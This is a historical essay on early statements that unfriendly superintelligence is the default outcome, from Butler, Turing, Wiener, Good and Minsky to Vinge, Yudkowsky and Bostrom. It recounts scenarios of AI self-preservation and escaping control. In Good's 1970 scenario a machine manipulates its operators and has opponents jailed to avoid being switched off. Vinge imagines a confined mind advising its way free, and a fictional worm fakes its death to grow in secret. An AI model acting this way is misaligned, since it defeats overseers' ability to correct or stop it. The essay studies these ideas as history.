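# The earliest statements that unfriendly AI is the default outcome

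## What the claim says and how to recognise an early version

The default claim is the view that a superintelligent AI will be bad for humans unless somebody does something specific to prevent it. Many people who worry about advanced AI hold some form of it. On this view, ordinary development leads to a bad outcome even if the AI's makers mean well and the AI resents no one. The claim reached a wide public in the 2010s, but most of its parts appear in essays, mailing-list posts and self-published web documents from before 2005. Many of their writers were impatient for superintelligence to arrive.

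The two most important authors are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, was posting about superintelligence by November 1996. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was at the London School of Economics in 1997 when he put a paper on the web about how soon superintelligence might come. Both wrote to the Extropians list, a mailing list that began in 1991 and drew people keen on life extension, nanotechnology and other radical technology. SL4, a smaller list that Yudkowsky ran from 2000, was for people who already took such things for granted. Its name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale Yudkowsky created. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what a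 person could take in stride, not what they merely knew about.

### The parts

The default claim is a conclusion, and it takes several premises to get there. Early authors often held one or two of them without the others, so it helps to keep them apart:

- The mind-variety claim: possible minds differ enormously, and most of them would not value humans. (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis of 2012, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is a close relative.)
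- The complexity-of-value claim: human values have many parts, and an AI's goal can easily leave out something essential.
- The indifference claim: the danger is an AI that uses the world for its own goal without caring about people, and not one that hates them.
- The power premise: the first superintelligence could be too powerful for anyone to correct.

No single item on that list is enough to establish the conclusion. Minds might vary enormously, and nearly all of them might care nothing for humans, but nothing bad follows if the builders reliably pick one of the few that do care. Most ways of piling up steel do not make a bridge, but engineers can still build bridges because they don't choose arrangements at random. The claim about the variety of minds therefore has to be combined with some reason to think that the builders would choose badly.

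Complexity of value is a candidate for that reason, but it is not enough by itself. An AI with an incomplete goal is only a faulty product as long as somebody can notice the fault and switch the AI off. Indifference is also harmless by itself. A pocket calculator, for example, is indifferent to its owner. Power that nobody can check would be good if the machine that held it were kind, which is roughly what a number of people in the 1990s expected.

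### The vocabulary

Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, and he counted social skills and general wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open what it runs on, which could be one computer, a network of computers or brain tissue in a dish. Bostrom (1998) posted a similar definition to the Extropians list in *FAQ: - superintelligence*, and also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

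In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a Singularity Institute design document, Yudkowsky (2001) used "superintelligence" more loosely, to mean ability enormously beyond the human level. He also mentioned a common distinction between "weak" superintelligence (human thought at enormous speed) and "strong" superintelligence (a gap like that between a human and a chimpanzee or dog). This distinction is unrelated to the weak and strong readings of the default claim below.

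The same document has the clearest early account of goals. A supergoal is something an AI wants for its own sake. A subgoal is something it wants only because it predicts that this will lead to something else it wants. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that wants a wet sponge has the subgoal of putting a dry sponge in water. It keeps that subgoal only as long as it wants a wet sponge and expects the water to work.

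Convergent subgoals are subgoals that are useful for very many different supergoals. The usual examples are acquiring matter and computing power, which would help an AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi as well as one whose goal is to cure malaria. These subgoals make indifference to people dangerous in a capable machine, though it was harmless in a calculator, because the machine has a reason to take things that people need and no reason of its own to stop.

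The power premise uses two more terms. A seed AI is an AI built to understand and improve itself, so that each version is better at producing the next. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks. Nobody was very exact about the timing. Yudkowsky gives "days or hours" in his glossary and "weeks or hours" in a table near the front. Bostrom's contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short answers to one question, also gives weeks or hours. The exact figure hardly matters, because the argument depends only on the rise being too quick for people to step in.

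Yudkowsky concluded that a hard takeoff would give the first self-modifying AI to pass the human level, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. His rule was "Get it right the first time", whereas futurists of the time tended to assume that somebody could always shut down a first version that went wrong.

An author can plan for an AI that nobody can stop without believing that one is likely, so these texts are not necessarily forecasts. Yudkowsky presented the rule as a "conservative" assumption in the engineer's sense. Someone planning the revenue of a toll bridge, he wrote, assumes that half as many drivers will come as expected, while the engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The engineer isn't predicting that traffic. Yudkowsky did also believe that such an AI was likely, and said that he thought an extremely rapid takeoff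 was the most likely scenario, but he made that a separate statement, and other authors may have made only one of the two.

### Two readings of "default"

The claim that unfriendly AI is the default outcome has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that an AI will not be benevolent if nobody works on making it so. The strong reading is that it will probably not be benevolent even if its builders try to make it so.

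The weak and strong readings differ greatly. Someone who holds the weak reading can still be entirely optimistic if he thinks that the work is easy or that somebody is bound to do it. The strong reading leaves much less room for optimism, because the outcome is probably bad even if the work gets done.

The weak and strong readings also depend on different premises. Mind variety, indifference and the power premise are roughly enough for the weak reading. If nobody aims at a mind that values people, the likely result is a mind that doesn't, and it will be powerful enough for that to matter. The strong reading also needs a reason why trying would fail, usually complexity of value combined with the thought that there is no second attempt. An author who writes in alarming terms but never discusses why a sincere effort might fail has probably not reached the strong reading.

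Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, for AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. His glossary applies the opposite term, "unFriendly AI", both to an AI built without Friendly AI design principles and to one that has gone through a "catastrophic failure of Friendliness", meaning an error that stops it from wanting to be Friendly at all. The term therefore covers both neglect and failed effort. For an AI beyond human level, the glossary informally describes either kind as exterminating humanity and taking people apart for spare atoms.

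That definition doesn't include the strong reading, which is a claim about odds. People can name an outcome without expecting it. Pilots, for example, have a word for a crash but don't expect one on most flights. To classify an early text, one has to find what its author expected to happen to builders who took the problem seriously, and often the author doesn't say.

Searching for the word "default" does not help much either. Yudkowsky used it in 2001, in quotation marks, for the course of events he expected, in which a single seed AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and develops advanced technology as fast as physics allows. The scenario as he described it could still end very well.

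An early version can be recognised by its reasoning. The author holds that a machine pursuing some goal will harm people as a by-product, unless someone does a particular kind of work. Many old warnings contain only part of this. An author who writes that intelligent machines might turn out badly asserts only a possibility, which is less than even the weak reading. Stories in which machines rebel out of resentment predict disaster, but from a cause that the indifference claim rejects. Such texts can be precursors of the default claim, but they are not instances of it.

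### The surviving record

Gaps in the archives make it hard to tell who said these things first, and the worst gap is at the start. For its first five years the Extropians list was private, and subscribers needed a poster's permission to forward a message. In August 1996 someone asked whether an archive existed. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, answered that publishing one would mean either getting permission from a great many people or being blamed by them, and that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost". A day later the list's co-founder, More (1996), replied officially in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that there was no archive of the first five years and that the current one had started a couple of weeks earlier.

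Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, learned that the list was older than he had thought and heard that nobody had archived the early days, which he compared to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More (1999), in a message with the same title, told him to relax and said that he had practically all of the list since 1991 or 1992, and that he believed at least a couple of other people did too. So "lost" was too strong, because the early messages still existed in 1999, though on private disks that historians could not reach.

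The forum post *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the record from July 1996 onward at about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. A commenter there adds that the successor list's archive begins about a year and a half after the old one ends, leaving a second gap, in the early 2000s.

For a long time the public part was also hard to search. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) is the earliest serious attempt at a chronology. Lukeprog is Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. He stopped his timeline at 1993 and wrote that the list's discussions from before 1998 were private. Wei Dai, a programmer and longtime participant in these circles, commented that the archive contained messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Dai had also noticed that the host's settings blocked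 search engines, so none of the posts appeared in Google, and he set up a mirror to fix this. Claims made before 2012 about who said something first therefore deserve some suspicion.

Date stamps also need checking. The index *Extropians By Subject* for one folder of 1,633 messages, from around August 2000, runs from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computers had the wrong date. Dates that people typed themselves can be wrong too. Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list on 5 April in *LIST: Singularitarians* and gave the launch date as 11 April in one place and "Sunday, March 11th" in another, but only the April date was a Sunday.

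That list is a separate gap. It was for people who wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. Yudkowsky vetted the members, who were to treat any message not marked "public" as semi-confidential. Its charter excluded ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, so the list may not have held much about the default claim. But the charter made an exception for topics too sensitive to discuss in public, and any messages on those topics would be the most useful to read. There were other side lists. den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, quoted a subscriber who had just created one on the nature of superintelligence.

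SL4's archive is in better shape and reaches back to the spring of 2000. Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article* replied on 2 April to a message of 12 March. But the archive is hard to read through. Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay for a more readable copy, and a volunteer who joined all the messages together got a 128-megabyte file that crashed his browser. The list was also moderated. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics, so the absence of a basic objection in a given month doesn't show that nobody had it.

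Web pages raise the opposite worry, since the surviving text may be later than it looks. Bostrom's 1997 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, survives as version 1.1, from 10 December 1997, on another person's website, and as a later version on his own (Bostrom 1998). The definition of superintelligence is nearly word for word the same in both, so it is safe to date it to 1997. The surrounding text did change, as the paper "attempts to outline" the case for superhuman AI within a few decades in the older copy but outlines it in the later one.

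*Creating Friendly AI* changed much faster: its version history shows that Yudkowsky expanded it from 187 kilobytes in January 2001 to 909 in June. The PDF that people read today is dated June 2001, but its reference list includes a paper from 2002 and a web page accessed in November 2012, so at least the references come from a later edition. Nothing suggests that anyone changed the argument, but a single telling phrase in the PDF is weaker evidence about the 2001 text than the date on the title page suggests.

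For any of these ideas, "first" can therefore only mean "earliest found", and a new discovery could push almost any date back. A related lesson lukeprog drew from his timeline, which starts in 1863, is that the ideas changed gradually as they passed from one person to the next, rather than arriving all at once in the heads of a few great men.

The lack of a known statement from before July 1996 is especially weak evidence that nobody had made the claim. Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, went through the archive and was repeatedly surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. Since the debate was that far along in the first months of the public record, some of it very likely began in the previous five years of private messages, which Max More said he still had.

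## Warnings about machine purposes before 1993

Books and journals survive better than private e-mail, so the older history of the claim is easier to trace than its history in the early 1990s. By then people had been publishing warnings about intelligent machines for well over a century. These warnings contain three different ideas, which later readers often merge:

- Replacement: machines become a superior race and take our place at the top, much as people came to dominate other animals.
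- Literal obedience: a machine does exactly what somebody told it to do, and this turns out not to be what he wanted.
- Unrelated goals: a machine pursues something that has nothing to do with people, and harms them because they are in the way or because it can use what they need.

Of these ideas, only that of unrelated goals is the claim that machines would be indifferent to people. It is also harder to remedy. People who fear being replaced can stop building machines or accept them as successors, and those who fear literal obedience can word their instructions more carefully. Careful wording helps little against unrelated goals, because the builder never gave the machine any concern for people.

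### Machines as successors

The 2012 timeline that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog begins with a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". The English writer Samuel Butler wrote the letter, which is now in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Applying Darwin's ideas to machinery, he argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the great steamships far faster than animals or plants had ever developed, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. A January 2025 Slashdot item, *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, presents the letter as a prophecy of disaster.

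The middle of the letter is much more cheerful. Butler expected the machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and thought that people would probably be better off than in their present "wild" state. He reasoned that the machines would treat people well out of self-interest, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He noticed that this reason would no longer hold if machines could reproduce without help, but he thought that was very far off.

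Butler's machines also have no goals. He gave them the calm of "a spirit that knows no wants", so they can't want anything at our expense. The letter therefore contains the idea of replacement and a rough version of the power premise, but neither of the other two ideas. It is also hard to know how seriously Butler meant it. Two years later, in the same newspaper, he wrote that "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, had been wrong to treat machines as living things that would triumph over mankind. He now argued that machines were extra limbs, like an umbrella or a railway train.

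Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, took up the idea in 1951 and credited Butler. *Irony with a Point*, a 2023 study of Turing, quotes the passage. Turing wrote that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

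Turing thus stated the power premise as an expectation, which is more than most later authors did. But he didn't say what goals the machines would have, or what they would do once in control. In another warning from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he wrote, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species, so the harm he had in mind there was to human pride.

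### Instructions carried out too well

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) applied literal obedience, an old theme in folk tales, to machines. In Muehlhauser's summary, a race of machines follows a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", interfering with every aspect of human life and lobotomising people who resist. Muehlhauser filed the story under both the "fragility and complexity of human values" and "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's later term for fulfilling a goal in a way that the person who set it would hate.

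Williamson's story is a good example of perverse instantiation, but it illustrates complexity of value less clearly. The machines' goal leaves out one thing, respect for people's wish to run their own lives, and the word "obey" does not protect that wish once it conflicts with "guard". A reader might conclude that human values are complex, but might equally conclude that the directive needed one more clause, or that "obey" should have ranked above "guard". The complexity-of-value claim requires a further argument that another gap will turn up after each repair.

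Muehlhauser took that argument from later sources, citing Yudkowsky's work of 2008 and a 2012 paper of his own to explain the machines' behaviour. His judgement therefore fairly describes what a modern reader can find in the story, but it overstates what Williamson had established by 1947. The machines also guard people too closely for the story to be an early case of indifference.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He made an argument about literal obedience in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he attacked the comfortable belief that a machine can only do what people have put into it.

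As evidence, Wiener cited IBM's checkers programs, which reviewed the record of past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it. He concluded that learning machines can be original and that they escape the complete control of their makers.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but he warned that this could come long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism could no longer change anything. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver has time to react. This can happen with any machine that is faster than people, even if it is no more intelligent.

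Wiener argued that people cannot rely on being able to switch a machine off, because control depends on feedback, which requires information as well as the power to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch and not know when to use it. If he programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

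If nobody can correct the machine in time, its purpose has to be right at the start. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

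Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener argued that people should expect the same thing in real life wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together without fully communicating their purpose. He warned that when one of them acts too fast for the other to intervene, and its actions are irrevocable, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

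Wiener's warning is close to the weak reading of the default claim. He expected bad results, even without malice, unless people made sure that the machine's purpose was the one they wanted. His reasoning is also much the same as Yudkowsky's rule of getting it right the first time, except that Wiener relied on how fast the machine operates and Yudkowsky on how fast it improves itself. But the worst damage in Wiener's examples is a bankrupt owner or a ruined country, and no machine takes over the world. The machines' goals are also slightly wrong versions of ours rather than unrelated to them.

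Wiener did not say how often people would get the purpose wrong, or argue that careful people would fail. He came a little nearer to that in 1964, when he worried that people would have to ask an "inexorable machine" the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it would arrive at its answers (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

The 1960 article also contains the idea of replacement, in a separate argument about slavery. Wiener wrote that a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners, and that the dominance Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines improved. This argument is independent of the one about badly stated purposes.

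### Good on the aims of machines

A year before Wiener's lecture, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, connected the fate of humanity to the goals that people give machines. At the end of a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which IBM issued as a report the following June, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. "The important thing", he added, "will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

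Good gave no odds for the two outcomes and did not suggest that the aim would be hard to instil. The aim was also uncomfortably close to the directive that Williamson's machines had followed, yet Good did not discuss how an order to serve people might go wrong. He recognized that the machines would be powerful and that their goal mattered, but he had no reason to expect that builders would get the goal wrong.

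Good suspected that a mechanical brain would not be very useful until it was close to a critical size. In that case, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that the first really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant it would arrive roughly between 1972 and 1989.

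Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is more hopeful than people tend to remember. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage of Good's nearly always leave out that condition and the paper's opening sentence.

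The proviso is odd because Good relied on the machine to explain how to control it, but a machine will only explain this honestly if it is already docile. He did not say what would make it docile in the first place. He did expect the machine to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child, and he thought that man would probably construct it "in his own image". He therefore did not hold the mind-variety claim, at least about the first such machine. Machines would design the later ones, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use.

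Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. Another author had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good proposed a million times that for the machine, a "megakeynes", but said that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant.

By 1970 Good was more worried. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. In passages reproduced in Muehlhauser's timeline, he considered the suggestion that people could simply cut the power. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid. It could choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned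 or executed.

Good's scenario differs from Wiener's, in which the machine's owner doesn't know in time that he should use the switch. In Good's scenario, people may know that they should switch the machine off, but it has made sure that they can't. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He described what a machine might do to stay switched on, which is a standard example of a convergent subgoal, but he did not explain why it would try to. Later authors explained that a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running.

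Good also imagined a society of machines carrying on after human extinction in a complex and interesting way. If machines can't be conscious, he thought, this would be pointless, because "there would be no one there to be interested". He called this a zombie world. He still considered it better than many human societies, which had kept most of their people in misery and so had negative total utility, while a zombie world would have zero utility.

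Muehlhauser lists this passage as an early case of "pointless" optimisation by a superintelligence. That label can mislead, because Good's machine society is pointless in the sense that nobody in it has any experiences, and he said nothing about the machines pursuing a silly or arbitrary goal. Someone could accept that such a society is possible and still believe that most superintelligent machines would share human values.

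In 1982 Good came closer to the idea that the right goal is hard to write down. He observed that philosophers had worked on their problems for 2,500 years and were nowhere near a solution. He asked whether people had to solve those problems before they could design an adequate ethical machine, or could perhaps build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. Building the machine first has the same gap as the 1965 proviso, since people would have to be able to trust the machine before anyone had worked out its ethics.

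### Minsky's warning about wishes

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, had long worried about control. The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that the limited human mind "may not be able to control such immense mentalities". *The Mind of the Machine* quotes him calling it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Both remarks are about machines' power, but Minsky wrote about their goals in his afterword to *True Names*, a short novel by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer whose 1993 essay made the technological singularity famous.

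Minsky's own variant of the afterword, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984), is dated 1 October 1984. A post by Muehlhauser, copied on Longterm Wiki, dates the original to 1983. The printed version mentions the Macintosh, which Apple launched in January 1984, so Minsky probably revised at least part of it after that.

Minsky predicted that people would stop writing detailed procedures and would instead express their intentions to very capable programs, which would write the code. He saw several risks in this, including that people would leave the choice of means to a servant. The more choice the servant has, the more ways it can misinterpret the goal, and people may not notice until it is too late to turn back. Minsky cited "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", as Wiener had.

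Minsky added a risk that Wiener had not considered. He thought people deceive themselves when they believe that they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly enough. That belief assumes that somewhere in the mind there is a self with pure and unmixed wishes, but Minsky argued that "we simply aren't made that way". Wiener had warned against giving a machine a poor copy of our real purpose. If Minsky was right, we may have no clear purpose to copy, and more careful wording would not solve the problem.

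Minsky's "ultimate risk" was that people would design goal-achieving programs that make themselves increasingly powerful through learning and "self-evolution". He expected this to tempt people because they would gain power and be spared the effort of working out their own desires. He suggested that someone with three wishes from a genie might well use the first to ask what he wants most. With machines that powerful, he thought, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

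Minsky's text comes closer to the strong reading than any earlier one in this group. He discussed self-improvement, a small error with very large consequences, and a reason why people might fail to say what they want even when they try, but he did not combine them into one argument. The word "careless" suggests that careful designers would be safe, while his point about self-deception suggests that they might not be. He gave no probability either way.

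Minsky's examples are also mixed. He mentioned Williamson's robots, who protect people from themselves; the computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, which protects them from an unsuspected enemy; and HAL in *2001*, which decides that the crew is not up to its own mission. Only his last example, the Mailman, comes near to having unrelated goals. Minsky described the Mailman, the villain of Vinge's novel, as having "motives of its very own".

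Vinge's *True Names*, which he finished in January 1980, gives a different explanation. The Mailman began as a government program for protecting computer systems. The government cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy running, and over the years it grew in power and awareness. It was "only doing what he had been designed to do", and had begun to protect the system from everyone, including its owners. Because the program followed its purpose literally, strengthened itself and was neglected, Vinge's villain illustrates Minsky's warning better than Minsky's own description of it does.

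Later writers often credit Minsky with a much sharper example, in which a machine asked to solve a hard mathematical problem takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. If he had published it in 1984, it would be a very early statement of the indifference claim, and it would include a convergent subgoal. But the example does not appear in his October 1984 variant or in the printed afterword's discussion of the risks. Minsky may have used it in a talk or another paper. Until someone finds that source, the attribution has no primary text or date to support it. Yudkowsky's version, the "Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe", dates from 2001.

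The idea that a machine would seize resources is, by itself, older and comes from fiction. Muehlhauser found it in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which an intelligent computer worm learns to preserve itself, acquire resources and fake its own death so it can grow in secret.

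## Why many expected a superintelligence to be moral, 1993 to 2000

Most of the decade's arguments about superintelligence started from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored that March. Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought people's existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

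Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He thought the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". He called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility" and suspected it might not be the scariest. Larger minds might use human-equivalent minds as components, some of them only to process signals.

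He did not think people could lock such a machine up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over a few years the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

Vinge's objection to building rules into the machine differs from the one people make today, that the rules might not work. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the dangerous models. He took for granted that somebody could write rules that worked, and even called the "Asimov dream" of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities a wonderful one.

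The essay contains the power premise in full but little else of the default claim. Vinge did not discuss what the machine would want, so the essay lacks both mind variety and complexity of value. He also gave no reason why it would kill anyone. The nearest he came was a remark borrowed from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. In the magazine version, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suggested that a creature built from scratch might be "a much more benign entity" than an enhanced human, because it would lack our evolutionary history of deadly competition. The mind-variety claim counts against this, since a mind built from scratch would also lack whatever kindness evolution gave us.

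### The belief that the Powers would be ethical

Vinge had left the machine's motives open, and some of his keenest readers, including Yudkowsky, assumed they would be good. In November 1996 Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians list. In the announcement (Yudkowsky 1996, in *Sites*), he described the essay as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

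Ten days later, in a letter to someone whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky put the Singularity at about 2025 (*Nanotechnology*, 1996). He assumed that a brain performs 10^17 operations a second, that computers of the day performed 10^12, and that their speed doubles every eighteen months. At that rate, computers would match the brain after about 17 doublings, or 25 years. He expected them to then do the research themselves, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before. These later doublings would take eighteen months, nine months, four and a half months and so on, for a total of three years. He cheerfully described these arguments as "totally implausible".

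Yudkowsky (1998) gives the clearest account of what he had expected to happen to people. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, from September of that year, he recalled that he had been sure "the Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" is Vinge's word for superintelligences), and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself. He was still sure of their ethics, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He thought efficiency alone might require it, even if the Powers did not feel threatened by people.

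His 2001 glossary uses nearly the same image for an *unFriendly* AI. In 1998, however, the machine that takes people apart is a moral one, and he was prepared to accept its decision. He therefore described the resource motive in the indifference claim before he thought that such an outcome would be a mistake. He also wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly depended on whether the probability of the dark outcomes was 0% or 90%. In a message that Paul Hughes, another subscriber, quoted that December, he wrote that he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew that doing so would result in our death.

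Yudkowsky's confidence depended on three premises: that some choices are objectively right, that a superintelligence would find out which, and that it would then act accordingly. He was unsure of the first. In February 1997 he thought that an objective goal might have to be engineered, because he could not point to one that anyone could discover. When asked in December 1998 whether objective morality exists, he replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know".

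In autobiographical essays from 2008, he described his younger self as believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. He wrote those essays a decade later, when he was arguing the opposite and using his own past as a warning. His posts from the time confirm that he held this belief, but with much more doubt than the essays suggest. He tolerated the doubt because he had an argument that seemed to hold whether or not anything mattered.

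### Acting as if something matters

The argument comes from "Coding a Transhuman AI" (1998), Yudkowsky's design document for a seed AI, and he restated it for Bostrom on the list in February 1999. The argument concerns an AI that starts with no goals.

Let p be the probability that at least one goal has real value, so that 1 − p is the probability that every goal has a value of zero. The AI has to choose between two actions, A and B. If something matters, they are worth V(A) and V(B). If nothing matters, both are worth nothing. Then:

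- expected value of A = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0
- expected value of B = p × V(B) + (1 − p) × 0

For any p above zero, A is the better choice exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B). The AI can therefore ignore the possibility that nothing matters, just as a gambler can ignore the rounds in which every bet pays the same. It only has to act as if something matters, without having to believe it.

At this point the AI has a goal but doesn't know what it is. It can reason that thinking about the goal would help, and that a more intelligent mind would be better at working it out, so becoming superintelligent is a subgoal of the unknown goal. Once the AI knows what is valuable, it pursues that. Yudkowsky arrived at his interim meaning of life by reasoning the same way about his own life.

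Yudkowsky (1998) also accepted that if p really is zero, a superintelligence would go quiet once it became certain that all goals have zero value. In *Singularity Analysis*, he listed this among the reasons superintelligences might leave humanity alone and gave it a "moderate" probability. He didn't worry about it, because by his own argument it made no difference to what anyone should do.

In this argument, the case where nothing has objective value cancels out only if the AI has no goals. An AI built to compute digits of pi would still rank its options by how many digits they produce, even if nothing had objective value, so that case would still affect its choice. If it then discovered the true morality, and even a proof of it, that would give it no reason to stop computing pi.

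Even the supposedly blank AI has a built-in disposition to rank actions by their objective value and take the best one. A system with no goals would have no reason to rank actions at all. The argument might describe one way to design an AI that looks for the right goal, but it gives no reason to expect that AIs in general would look for it.

The two cases leave out the possibility that what is right differs from one agent to another. Yudkowsky soon allowed for this, writing in March 1999 that he had "decoupled" the system from objective morality. In his new version, the AI just assumes that one option is "most correct", and readers may add "to the AI" if they like. That change makes the argument easier to accept, but it removes the reason to think the AI's answer would be good for anyone else.

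### Bostrom's objection

On 4 December 1998, Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, he argued, one of them might be that those now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity. In that case, if waiting one year would greatly improve everyone's chances, it would be right to wait.

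Yudkowsky replied the same day that if this was truly the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, so people could leave it to them. If they turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". He was in a hurry because he thought the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

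Hal Finney, another subscriber, questioned the idea of a single correct morality. Finney (1998) defined a moral system as any procedure that ranks the available actions from best to worst in every situation. On that definition there are potentially infinitely many moral systems, because there are infinitely many computer programs. This closely resembles the mind-variety claim, but Finney was asking what "absolute morality" could mean and made no prediction about what an AI would want. Yudkowsky repeated the blank-slate argument in reply, asking why anyone should get up in the morning if nothing makes one system the correct one.

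Bostrom's next message, written between 4 and 6 December, survives in Yudkowsky (1998), a reply that quotes it at length. Bostrom wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he didn't see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but he called it "a different question" whether it would be motivated to act on what it recognised. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

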